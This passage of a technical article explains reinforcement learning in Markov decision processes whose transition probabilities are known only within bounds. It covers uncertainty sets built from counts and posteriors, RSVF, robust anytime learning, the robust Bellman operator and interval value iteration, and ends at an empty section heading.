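# Reinforcement learning when transition probabilities are known only within bounds: worst-case, risk-sensitive and conservative policy optimisation

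## Markov decision processes with uncertain transitions

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from rewards to act well over a sequence of steps. To plan ahead, the agent needs to know how likely each action is to lead to each result, but limited data rarely determine those probabilities exactly. The agent may know only that the probability that an action succeeds is between 30 and 90 per cent. Acting well can then mean maximising the return under the worst probabilities within the bounds, giving extra weight to bad outcomes, limiting how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done, or changing an existing way of acting only when the change is safe. Each approach has its own literature, but they all use the same underlying model, the Markov decision process.

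### The model with known probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, and a *transition kernel* $P$, which gives the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each such move. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

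A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it may randomise; a *stationary* policy depends only on the current state. Following $\pi$ under the kernel $P$ produces a random stream of rewards, and the usual objective is the expected discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

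The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. One can also interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability, at each step, that the process stops and yields no further reward. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) traces this interpretation to the original model of the 1950s.

Write $v(s)$ for the best expected return available from state $s$. The Bellman equation ties these values together. The best return from $s$ is the best immediate reward plus discounted future value that a single action can offer:

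$$v(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

With finitely many states and actions, this equation has exactly one solution, and taking a maximising action in every state is an optimal policy. This policy is stationary, needs no randomisation, and is optimal from every starting state.

Value iteration solves the equation by repetition. Start from any guess $v_0$, put it into the right-hand side, and take the result as the next guess:

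$$v_{k+1}(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v_k(s')\big].$$

The largest error over all states shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ on each sweep. Policy iteration works on policies instead. It computes the value $v^{\pi_k}$ of the current policy exactly, by solving a system of linear equations, and then switches to

$$\pi_{k+1}(s)\in\arg\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^{\pi_k}(s')\big],$$

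stopping when no switch helps, at which point the policy is optimal.

A three-state example from Grand-Clément's notes illustrates value iteration and policy iteration. From the start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, while action 2 swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0, and both lead straight back to the start. If $p$ is above one half, action 1 is best and the start state has value $\gamma p/(1-\gamma^2)$, or 2.61 for $p=0.55$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Value iteration from an initial guess of zero gives the start state a value of 0.50 after two sweeps and 0.90 after four, and the value then rises towards 2.61. If policy iteration starts from the wrong policy (always action 2), the start state's value is 2.13 under that policy and 2.22 if action 1 is taken once before reverting to it. Policy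 iteration therefore switches to action 1, and the next round leaves the policy unchanged.

### What the agent does not know

All of this assumes that $P$ is known. In applications, planners usually have to estimate it from past data. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, wrote that the common practice at the time was to ignore the statistical errors and optimise as if the estimate were correct. The single best guess at the kernel, used in this way, is called a *nominal model*.

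The alternative is to carry the bounds along. An *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all transition kernels that the agent's bounds leave possible. A simple one contains every kernel whose entries all lie within some margin $\epsilon$ of the estimate $\hat P$:

$$\mathcal{P}=\big\{P:\ |P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for all } s,a,s'\big\}.$$

The margin can differ from entry to entry, with wider margins where there is less data. For each state and action, the probabilities of the next states must sum to one, so raising one to the top of its range means lowering others. An uncertainty set specifies which kernels are possible but, unlike a Bayesian prior, doesn't rank any of them as more likely than another.

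Such a problem involves two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is chance in the outcome when the transition kernel is known, as with a fair coin. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance of which kernel is the true one. Iyengar, following decision analysis, calls the first "uncertainty" and the second "ambiguity". An ordinary MDP already includes aleatoric uncertainty, and course slides from PRISM, a software tool for verifying probabilistic models, define an uncertain MDP as an MDP plus epistemic uncertainty.

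The practical difference is that observation can reduce epistemic uncertainty. In the three-state example with $\gamma=0.9$, if the agent knows that $p$ is exactly one half, every trip from the start state is a coin flip and no policy has an expected return above 2.37. If instead $p$ is either 0 or 1 and the agent does not know which, picking the first action at random makes the first trip a coin flip too. But the result reveals $p$, so the agent can reach the good state on every later trip, for an expected return of 4.29 whichever value $p$ has. A nominal model that sets $p$ to one half in both cases gives the right odds for the first trip but does not distinguish the cases.

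### Why the best estimate misleads

A small error in the transition probabilities can cause a large error in a policy's estimated value, because its effect compounds over many periods. A machine that earns 1 in every period it runs, and keeps running with probability $p$ after each one, has value $1/(1-\gamma p)$. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the machine is worth about 50 if $p=0.99$ and about 25 if $p=0.97$, so an error of two percentage points can halve the estimated value. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave this sensitivity as their reason for seeking a method that guards against estimation error.

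The same formula shows that an unbiased estimate of $p$ can produce a biased estimate of the value. If the true $p$ is 0.98 and the data yield 0.97 or 0.99 with equal probability, the true value is 33.6, but the computed values average 37.7. The calculation does not yet involve a choice between actions, so the bias comes entirely from the curvature of the value as a function of $p$. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* derives closed-form approximations for this bias and for the variance of the estimated value, and checks them against the mailing and purchase records of a mail-order catalogue firm.

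Choosing between actions makes matters worse, in a way that has a direction. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero and the agent's estimate of each is off by independent noise with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased. But the agent picks the largest of the three, and the largest of three such draws averages about 0.85, so the agent should expect to be disappointed by that much. In general,

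$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big]\ \ge\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a],$$

where $X_a$ is the noisy estimate for action $a$. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Maximisation selects for estimates that err upwards, and the more options there are, and the noisier their estimates, the stronger the selection.

In an MDP, the error also spreads from one state to the states that lead to it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example in which the agent can stop at once for a reward of 0 or move on, also for 0, to a state B with many actions. Each action in B gives a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so moving on is the worse choice. But if B has ten actions and the agent has tried each once, the highest of the ten observed rewards will on average be about 1.4. The Bellman equation carries this overestimate back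 to the first state, where it makes moving on look better than stopping.

*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) analyses when overestimation leads to bad decisions. The loss is greatest when the gap in value between two actions is about as large as the noise. If the gap is much larger, the agent rarely confuses the actions, and if they are nearly equal, confusing them does little harm. However, bias that spreads from one state to another can make the agent choose a much worse action if that action leads to a region whose values are badly inflated.

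One remedy, proposed by Smith and Winkler, is to correct the estimates before comparing them, using Bayesian methods. These move each estimate towards the agent's prior belief, giving the prior more weight when the estimate is noisier. This works if the agent has a sound prior. Nilim and El Ghaoui object that a Bayesian treatment of an MDP needs a complete prior distribution over the transition probabilities, which they consider hard to supply in practice. An agent that knows only bounds on those probabilities needs another decision rule.

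### Two actions with bounded odds

The smallest problem that shows the difficulty has one decision and two actions. The familiar action succeeds with probability $p$ in $[0.5, 0.6]$, and the unfamiliar action with probability $q$ in $[0.3, 0.9]$. The two probabilities vary independently, so every pair of values in these ranges is possible, and learning one would not narrow the range of the other. Success gives a reward of 10 and failure gives 0, so each action's expected reward is ten times its probability of success.

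| Action | Probability of success | Expected payoff | Payoff at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 to 0.6 | 5 to 6 | 5.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.3 to 0.9 | 3 to 9 | 6 |

This problem is an MDP with a start state, two actions and two final states. Its uncertainty set is the rectangle of all pairs $(p,q)$ within the bounds. The aleatoric uncertainty is similar for both actions, since a single attempt at either yields a reward of 10 or 0. The epistemic uncertainty is six times as large for the unfamiliar action, whose expected reward can vary by 6, compared with 1 for the familiar action.

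A planner that takes the midpoints as its nominal model picks the unfamiliar action, by 6 to 5.5. The midpoints would be the right summary if the agent thought every value in each range equally likely, but it knows only the bounds. Some kernels in the set make the unfamiliar action much better than the alternative and others make it much worse, so the choice depends on what the agent is trying to achieve as well as on the bounds.

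### Early history

Doubts about whether transition probabilities are known exactly are nearly as old as MDPs. In an MIT doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, Silver (1963) observed that practically every application to date had assumed exact parameters. In one version of Silver's Bayesian approach, the agent assigns a probability to each of several known transition matrices. In another, it keeps a continuous distribution over the transition probabilities and updates it as it observes transitions. Silver thought the version with several matrices might be a step towards combining Markov processes with game theory.

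In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973), Satia and Lave presented a game-theoretic formulation and a Bayesian one. For the game-theoretic formulation, they developed variants of policy iteration for two criteria. Max-min seeks the best return under the worst transition kernel, and max-max seeks the best return under the most favourable one. They also used the two results as lower and upper bounds in their search for a Bayesian solution. In *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994), White and Eldeib described the possible probabilities for each state and action by a finite list of linear inequalities, which can represent both statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood. They also gave new algorithms for finding the max-min policy.

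Computer scientists reached similar models by a different route. In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) defined a family of MDPs by upper and lower bounds on each transition probability and reward, and gave each state an interval of values instead of a single value. Their algorithm, interval value iteration, is an early method for planning against the worst case. They developed the model partly to compress MDPs. A companion paper by Dean, Givan and Leach, *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, groups states that behave almost alike and uses intervals to record how much the grouped states differ. The bounds there come from deliberate approximation rather than missing data. Later work, including the software package *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), which solves such problems, often calls the same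 model an "interval MDP".

Iyengar objected that earlier operations-research work took the set of possible kernels as given, without discussing how to construct it, and that solving the resulting problem took at least ten times as much computation as solving an ordinary MDP. Two papers from 2005 addressed both points and gave the field its present form. Iyengar (2005) showed that the Bellman equation and the standard algorithms carry over to the worst case under *rectangularity*, the condition that the probabilities at one state and action do not restrict those at another. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) studied the computational side of the same problem in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. In the conference version, they had argued that plain intervals can represent statistical error poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They built their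 sets from likelihood regions instead, and found that planning against the worst kernel in such a set increases computation by only a logarithmic factor over planning with the nominal model.

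## Where bounds on transition probabilities come from

Intervals and likelihood regions are two possible shapes for an uncertainty set. The shape matters because a cautious agent plans against the worst kernel in the set, which researchers describe as the choice of an opponent called *nature*. A policy's expected return under that kernel is its *worst-case value*. A set that is too small may leave out the true kernel, while one that is too large lets nature pick kernels that are very unlikely given the evidence, and the agent gives up return to guard against them.

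### Shapes of uncertainty set

For one state and one action, let $p$ be a distribution over the next states, $\hat p$ its estimate, and $v(s')$ the value of reaching $s'$. The worst case is the $p$ within the bounds that minimises $\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')$.

With *probability intervals*, each $p(s')$ has its own lower and upper limit. Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet*, describe how to find nature's choice. Nature gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst state until that state reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on until the total is one. Because intervals include no assumption about how errors in different entries are related, nature can set many entries to their limits at once.

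An *$L_1$ ball* limits the total error instead:

$$\Big\{p:\ \sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le d\Big\}.$$

Nature must take from some entries whatever it adds to others, so it can move at most $d/2$ of probability. It takes this from the best next state, then from the second best if the best runs out, and moves it to the worst. A radius of 2 imposes no restriction. Limiting the largest single error instead gives intervals of equal width, and using the Euclidean norm gives a round ball.

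A *likelihood region* contains every $p$ that makes the observed data sufficiently probable. If $\hat p$ is the list of observed frequencies, this is the set where $D(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le\rho$ for some threshold $\rho$. Here $D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{s'}q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $p$ fits data that come from $q$. Every $p$ in the region gives positive probability to each observed next state, but it can also give some probability to next states that have never been observed. Some papers reverse the divergence and require $D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\rho$. This excludes any $p$ that gives positive probability to a next state with zero probability under $\hat p$, which is a strong assumption when data are sparse.

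Sometimes the agent has a finite list of candidate kernels, as when a robot knows it is in one of five buildings but not which one. Nature picks one kernel from the list and has to keep it, so its choice at one state determines its choice at every other state, and the set is not rectangular. The best policy may then depend on earlier transitions, as Grand-Clément shows with the three-state example in which $p$ is either 0 or 1.

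A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions, where convex means that it contains every mixture of its members. For a single state and action, the intervals, balls and divergence regions are all credal sets. A finite list becomes one if all mixtures of its members are added. Adding them does not change the worst-case expected value over a single step, because the expected value of a mixture is a weighted average of the members' expected values. Infra-Bayesian agents apply the same idea to whole environments.

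### Sets from counts

Suppose the agent has tried an action $n$ times in a state with $S$ possible next states, and each result was an independent draw from the same true distribution $p^*$. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a short derivation of how far the observed frequencies $\hat p$ are likely to be from $p^*$. The $L_1$ distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any group of next states. For a fixed group $Q$, the observed frequency $\hat p(Q)$ is an average of $n$ yes-or-no results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, gives

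$$\Pr\big[\hat p(Q)-p^*(Q)\ge d/2\big]\le e^{-nd^2/2}.$$

There are $2^S-2$ groups, leaving out the empty one and the full one. Adding up their error probabilities gives

$$\Pr\big[\|\hat p-p^*\|_1\ge d\big]\le(2^S-2)\,e^{-nd^2/2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error probability $\delta$ and solving for $d$ gives the radius:

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2^S-2}{\delta}}.$$

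With 10 possible next states and 95 per cent confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the radius is about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.045 after 10,000. So after 100 observations, the worst case within the bounds can still shift 0.22 of probability from the best next state to the worst.

The adding-up step is a *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities. The agent needs it again to cover the whole kernel. With $m$ state–action pairs, it builds each set with error probability $\delta/m$, so all the sets hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The radius grows slowly with $m$, which enters only through a logarithm. Covering 10,000 pairs, each with 10 possible next states, raises the radius after 100 observations from 0.45 to 0.62, and about twice as many observations per pair bring it back to 0.45. The radius grows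 much faster with the number of possible next states, because $S$ enters the logarithm as $2^S$. If any of 1,000 states can follow each of those pairs, the radius after 100 observations is above 2, so the set rules out nothing. Reducing it to 0.45 takes about 7,000 observations of every pair.

Intervals need a separate bound for each transition probability. With $n$ samples and error probability $\delta$, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of $\pm\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ around the observed frequency, whatever the true probability is. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution and is much narrower near 0 and 1. If an outcome has not occurred in 100 attempts, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 0.14 by Hoeffding and 0.04 by Clopper–Pearson. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) divides the error probability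 among all the transitions and uses the interval from 0 to 1 for any action the agent has never tried.

The shape and the inequality both affect the worst case. Suppose that in 100 attempts an action led 25 times to each of four states, worth 0, 2, 8 and 10. The observed frequencies give an expected value of 5. Each row of the table is for a set built from these data, with a target of 95 per cent confidence for this one state and action.

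| Set | Nature's probabilities, worst state first | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, Hoeffding | 0.41, 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 | 2.5 |
| $L_1$ ball | 0.42, 0.25, 0.25, 0.08 | 3.3 |
| Intervals, Clopper–Pearson | 0.37, 0.33, 0.15, 0.15 | 3.4 |
| Likelihood region | 0.34, 0.29, 0.19, 0.17 | 3.9 |

The exact intervals do slightly better than the $L_1$ ball, so much of the pessimism in the first row comes from Hoeffding's inequality rather than from the use of intervals. The likelihood region does best, but its threshold comes from a large-sample approximation, and Petrik and Russell object that such regions have no finite-sample guarantee. Converting one shape into another also loosens the bounds. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) shows that the smallest set of intervals enclosing an $L_1$ ball is always looser than intervals built directly from the counts.

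In return for this work the agent gets a *coverage guarantee*. Let $\mathcal P$ be the set built from the data, $P^*$ the true kernel, $\pi$ the policy with the highest worst-case value over $\mathcal P$, and $z$ that value. Then

$$\Pr\big[R(\pi,P^*)\ge z\big]\ \ge\ \Pr\big[P^*\in\mathcal P\big].$$

Grand-Clément sets the proof as an exercise. The guarantee holds because, whenever the set contains $P^*$, the policy's return under $P^*$ is at least its lowest return over the set. It covers only expected return, so a single run can still fall below $z$.

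### Bayesian sets

A *credible set* contains the true kernel with probability at least $1-\delta$ under the posterior, which is a Bayesian agent's distribution over kernels after updating its prior on the data. To build one, Petrik and Russell draw many kernels from the posterior and centre the set on the posterior mean. For each state and action, they then choose the smallest radius that leaves out less than a fraction $\delta/m$ of the draws.

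In one of their examples, the agent starts from a uniform prior and then sees three next states 3, 2 and 5 times, respectively. At 90 per cent confidence for this one state and action, the concentration formula gives a radius of 0.9, while a normal approximation gives a credible radius of about 0.5. An informative prior can shrink the set further.

However, the two percentages mean different things. A concentration bound guarantees that, whatever the kernel is, at least 95 per cent of possible datasets lead to a set that contains it. A credible set treats the kernel itself as random and contains it with 95 per cent probability given the observed data. That probability is only as reliable as the prior, which Nilim and El Ghaoui thought hard to supply.

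### A guarantee without coverage

Both methods try to capture the true kernel. Petrik and Russell argue that this is more than a guarantee on the return requires. Suppose that planning against the worst case has produced a policy $\pi$ and a list of state values $\hat v$. For $\hat v$ to be a safe lower bound on the policy's true values, it is enough that in every state $s$, with $a=\pi(s)$,

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat v(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p^*_{s,a}(s')\,\hat v(s').$$

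If no single step overestimates the value of what follows, the total cannot be an overestimate either. This inequality involves only the values $\hat v$, but a set that contains $p^*_{s,a}$ satisfies it for every list of values, including those of policies the agent will never use.

For a fixed list $v$, the posterior gives a number $g$ such that the true expected value $\sum_{s'}p^*_{s,a}(s')\,v(s')$ is at least $g$ with probability $1-\delta/m$. A set of distributions then gives the required guarantee for $v$ if it contains at least one distribution whose expected value is at most $g$. Even a set with a single member can meet this condition, although it almost certainly leaves out the true distribution.

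The values and the set depend on each other, so Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, alternates between computing them. It starts from a guess at the values and builds a small $L_1$ ball for each state and action that is good enough for that guess. It then plans against these balls, adds the resulting values to its list, and rebuilds the balls to work for everything on the list. It stops when the balls are already good enough for the latest values. This is not guaranteed to happen, so after a fixed number of rounds the algorithm can fall back on credible sets for the state-action pairs whose balls are still not good enough.

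Their simplest test has one action leading to five states worth 1 to 5, a uniform prior, and a target of 95 per cent confidence. Over 200 simulated datasets of each size, the lower bounds from Hoeffding sets and credible sets were never too high. RSVF's bounds were too high 5 per cent of the time, the rate the target allows, and were closer to the true value. Using the posterior mean with no margin came closer still but gave no meaningful protection. The test favoured the Bayesian methods because the true probabilities came from the same prior the agent used.

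In RiverSwim, a small standard test problem with several states, RSVF again gave clearly tighter bounds than credible sets, which were only slightly better than Hoeffding sets. But all three methods had a violation rate of zero over 100 repetitions, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary. The same happened at 90 per cent confidence in a model of controlling a growing population. Petrik and Russell suspect that the sets' $L_1$ shape and rectangularity cause this excess caution. Rectangularity allows the worst distribution to occur for every state and action at once, although sampling errors are rarely all unfavourable together.

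### Sets that change as data arrive

An agent that keeps learning can recompute its confidence set from all the data so far. If it checks the set after every batch and uses the result to decide when to stop, the guarantee requires a further union bound over the checks. Pooling the data is also valid only if the kernel stays the same throughout.

Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use intervals that can recover from a bad start. Each transition has an interval $[\underline p,\overline p]$ and a range of strengths $[\underline n,\overline n]$, which express how many observations the interval is worth. After $k$ occurrences in $N$ new attempts, the limits become

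$$\underline p'=\frac{n\,\underline p+k}{n+N},\qquad \overline p'=\frac{n\,\overline p+k}{n+N}.$$

Here $n$ is the higher strength $\overline n$ if the new frequencies agree with the intervals and the lower strength $\underline n$ if they conflict, so conflicting data get more weight. The algorithm checks the lower and upper limits separately for conflict, then adds $N$ to both strengths.

In the experiments, the starting interval is almost $[0,1]$, with strengths of 5 and 10. If an action with two outcomes succeeds in 7 of its first 10 attempts, the interval for success becomes $[0.35,0.85]$. If the next 10 attempts all fail, the data conflict with the intervals, and the interval for success becomes $[0.21,0.51]$, which includes values that the earlier interval excluded. For environments that may change, the method caps the strengths so that old data cannot outweigh new data by too much.

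Across the test problems, which included aircraft collision avoidance and a slippery grid, these intervals led to an optimal policy sooner than the alternatives, although Hoeffding intervals did about as well on some. However, the intervals lack coverage, because their width shrinks as $1/N$ while sampling error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. With the strengths above, 10,000 observations leave an interval about 0.001 wide, but the standard error of a frequency near one half is 0.005. The interval will therefore usually miss the true probability, even though both its ends converge to it.

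### Bounds from known structure and merged states

Knowledge of how a system works can tighten the bounds. Schnitzer and colleagues' main example is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a message gets through is a weighted sum of the channels' unknown reliabilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with known weights that depend on the rover's position. Suppose data from a position that uses only channel 1 put $\theta_1$ between 0.6 and 0.8, and data from a position that uses both channels equally put $(\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$ between 0.5 and 0.6. Then $\theta_2$ must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. This gives the agent bounds for a position that uses only channel 2, even if it has no data from that position.

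However, probabilities at different positions now restrict one another, so the set is not rectangular and planning becomes much harder. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set by allowing different reliabilities for each state and action. Enlarging a set preserves the coverage guarantee but can lower the worst-case value. On their benchmarks, the enlarged sets still gave substantially tighter bounds than separate intervals did from the same data.

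Merging states produces bounds of a different kind. When Dean and colleagues merge a group of states $B$ into one, the probability of moving from $B$ to another group $C$ under action $a$ becomes the interval

$$\Big[\min_{s\in B}\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s,a),\ \ \max_{s\in B}\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big].$$

If three rooms lead to the corridor with probabilities 0.70, 0.72 and 0.75, the merged room leads there with a probability in $[0.70,0.75]$. The original MDP is generally not a member of the resulting family, since it has more states, and the actual probability can change between visits depending on which room the agent is in. Dean and colleagues nevertheless prove that bounds on value computed for the merged model hold for the original. If the original kernel is exact, these bounds hold with certainty, so there is no $\delta$ to choose. The intervals can be narrowed only by splitting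 the groups, which makes the model larger, and not by collecting more data.

### When the true kernel lies outside the set

If the true kernel lies outside the set, the worst-case value fails as a lower bound only if the chosen policy does worse under the true kernel than under every kernel in the set. The machine discussed earlier, for example, earns 1 in every period it runs, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the set puts its probability of continuing to run between 0.97 and 0.99, its worst-case value is 25. If the true probability is 0.995, which is outside the set, the machine is worth 67 and the bound still holds. If the true probability is 0.95, the machine is worth only 17, so the bound is wrong.

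The size of the shortfall depends on how far outside the set the kernel lies. If every true distribution is within an $L_1$ distance $\epsilon$ of the set for its state and action, the computed worst-case values $\hat v$ exceed the true values by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}\,\big(\max\hat v-\min\hat v\big).$$

This bound is loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1. For the machine with a true probability of 0.95, it allows a shortfall of 50, twice the computed value, but the actual shortfall is 8.

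The error probability $\delta$ accounts only for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. It does not account for dependence between observations, changes in the kernel since the agent collected the data, or transitions that the agent wrongly believes are impossible. Petrik and Russell, for instance, shrank the Hoeffding sets in their comparison by treating every transition missing from the data as impossible.

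Data can sometimes show that a structural assumption is wrong. In the rover problem, there may be no pair of reliabilities that fits all the intervals at once, which leaves the set empty. If the assumed structure is right, this happens with probability at most $\delta$, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty set as evidence that the structure is wrong. Separate intervals provide no such check, because the observed frequencies always satisfy them.

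The data do not determine $\delta$, so whoever designs the agent, or answers for its decisions, has to choose it. Petrik and Russell used 95 and 90 per cent confidence, and Schnitzer and colleagues used 99.9. A higher confidence level can change what the agent does, even though going from 95 to 99.9 per cent raises the radius in the 10-state example only from 0.45 to 0.53. Suppose a familiar action has succeeded in 550 of 1,000 attempts and an unfamiliar one in 65 of 100. With a Hoeffding interval for each at 95 per cent confidence, the lower limits are 0.507 for the familiar action and 0.514 for the unfamiliar one, so a worst-case planner picks the unfamiliar action. At 99 per cent they are 0.499 and 0.487, so it picks the familiar one.

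## The worst-case value of a policy and how to maximise it

The worst-case value of a policy $\pi$ over an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ is

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P),$$

and solving a *robust MDP* means finding the policy for which this number is highest. Direct search is hopeless, since the set usually contains infinitely many kernels, and even 50 states with two actions each allow about $10^{15}$ deterministic policies. The problem becomes tractable if the set is rectangular. In the *sa-rectangular* form, nature picks the distribution for each pair $(s,a)$ separately, from its own set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. Separate confidence intervals or $L_1$ balls for each state and action have this form.

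### The robust Bellman operator

In an sa-rectangular problem, the agent can find the worst distribution for each action and then take the action whose worst case is best. The *robust Bellman operator* $\mathcal T$ does this in every state at once. It turns a guess $v$ at the state values into a new guess:

$$(\mathcal T v)(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

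The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is the minimum over $p$.

Like its ordinary counterpart, the operator is a contraction, which means that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $\epsilon$ in every state. For one action and one distribution $p$, the two sums differ by at most $\gamma\epsilon$, because the probabilities sum to one. Now let $p$ be the distribution that minimises the sum for $v$. Under $u$, the same $p$ gives at most $\gamma\epsilon$ more, and the minimum for $u$ can only be lower than that. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives the reverse inequality, so the two minima also differ by at most $\gamma\epsilon$. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, since if every action's number moves by at most $\gamma\epsilon$, so does the largest. Hence

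$$\max_s\big|(\mathcal Tu)(s)-(\mathcal Tv)(s)\big|\ \le\ \gamma\,\max_s|u(s)-v(s)|.$$

It follows that exactly one list of values $v^*$ satisfies $v^*=\mathcal Tv^*$, and that applying $\mathcal T$ repeatedly approaches it from any starting guess.

This $v^*$ is the highest worst-case value the agent can achieve. The policy that takes the maximising action in every state achieves it. Under any kernel in the set, a one-step backup of $v^*$ with this policy gives at least $v^*$ in every state, so the policy's expected return is at least $v^*$. No policy can guarantee more, because the set contains the kernel that uses the minimising distribution for every state and action. Under that kernel, a one-step backup of $v^*$ gives at most $v^*$ for every action, so no policy's expected return exceeds $v^*$. This second argument requires that the distribution for each state and action can be chosen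 separately, since otherwise the kernel that combines the minimising distributions might not belong to the set.

The optimal policy is therefore stationary and deterministic, and it is best from every starting state. Randomising doesn't help, because nature chooses the transition probabilities for each action separately. A coin flip between actions with worst cases of 5 and 3 has a worst case of 4. Nature gains nothing by changing the kernel over time, since a single fixed kernel already limits every policy to a value of at most $v^*$.

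### Interval value iteration

When the bounds are intervals, applying $\mathcal T$ needs little more than sorting. Dean and colleagues observed that the worst kernel would be easy to select if one knew how the states rank by value. The ranking is unknown at the start, so their algorithm, interval value iteration, uses the ranking of the current guesses and updates it after every sweep:

1. Start from any guess $v_0$, such as zero in every state.
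2. For each state and action, sort the possible next states by their worth, $r(s,a,s')+\gamma v_k(s')$.
3. Let nature fill the intervals as before: lower limits first, then the rest to the worst next states.
4. Compute the expected worth of each action under these probabilities, and take the largest as $v_{k+1}(s)$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the values barely change.

Suppose an action has three possible next states, with values 0, 5 and 10. The lower bounds on their probabilities add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to divide among them.

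| Worth of next state | Interval | Worst-case probability | Best-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The worst next state receives another 0.3 of probability, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.4. The remaining 0.1 goes to the middle state, and the best state stays at its lower limit of 0.3. The expected value is $0.4\times0+0.3\times5+0.3\times10=4.5$.

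The ranking has to be updated because it can change as the value estimates improve. For example, suppose a state X leads to A or B, each with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. A gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. B gives no reward but leads to a state that gives 2 and then ends the process. With $\gamma=0.9$ and initial estimates of zero, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 after one sweep, so the worst case assigns B the maximum probability of 0.7. After two sweeps B is worth 1.8, and the worst case assigns the 0.7 to A instead. The value of X settles at $0.9\times(0.7\times1+0.3\times1.8)=1.12$. Keeping the earlier ranking would have given 1.40, which overstates the worst-case value.

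Because of the contraction, cutting the largest error to a thousandth of its initial size takes at most 66 sweeps for $\gamma=0.9$ and 688 for $\gamma=0.99$. The contraction also gives a stopping rule, because if no value changed by more than $c$ in the last sweep, the remaining error is at most $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$. If the starting guess is at or below $v^*$ in every state, so are all later guesses, and the agent can stop at any point with a valid lower bound on $v^*$.

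Each sweep takes little computation because the sorting rule finds the worst distribution without listing the corners of the set. The minimum always occurs at a corner, but a set of intervals can have a huge number of them. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with $2k+1$ next states, each with the interval from $\frac{1}{2k+2}$ to $\frac{3}{2k+2}$, that has $(2k+1)\binom{2k}{k}$ corners. With 21 next states, that is 3.9 million corners, whereas the rule only has to sort 21 numbers.

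The two-action example needs a single update. The worst cases are 5 for the familiar action and 3 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar action wins, whereas the planner that used midpoints chose the other. The upper limits play no part in the worst-case choice: the familiar action would win by the same margin if the unfamiliar one could succeed every time. (Minimax regret, another cautious criterion, does take the upper limits into account.)

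### Planning for the best case

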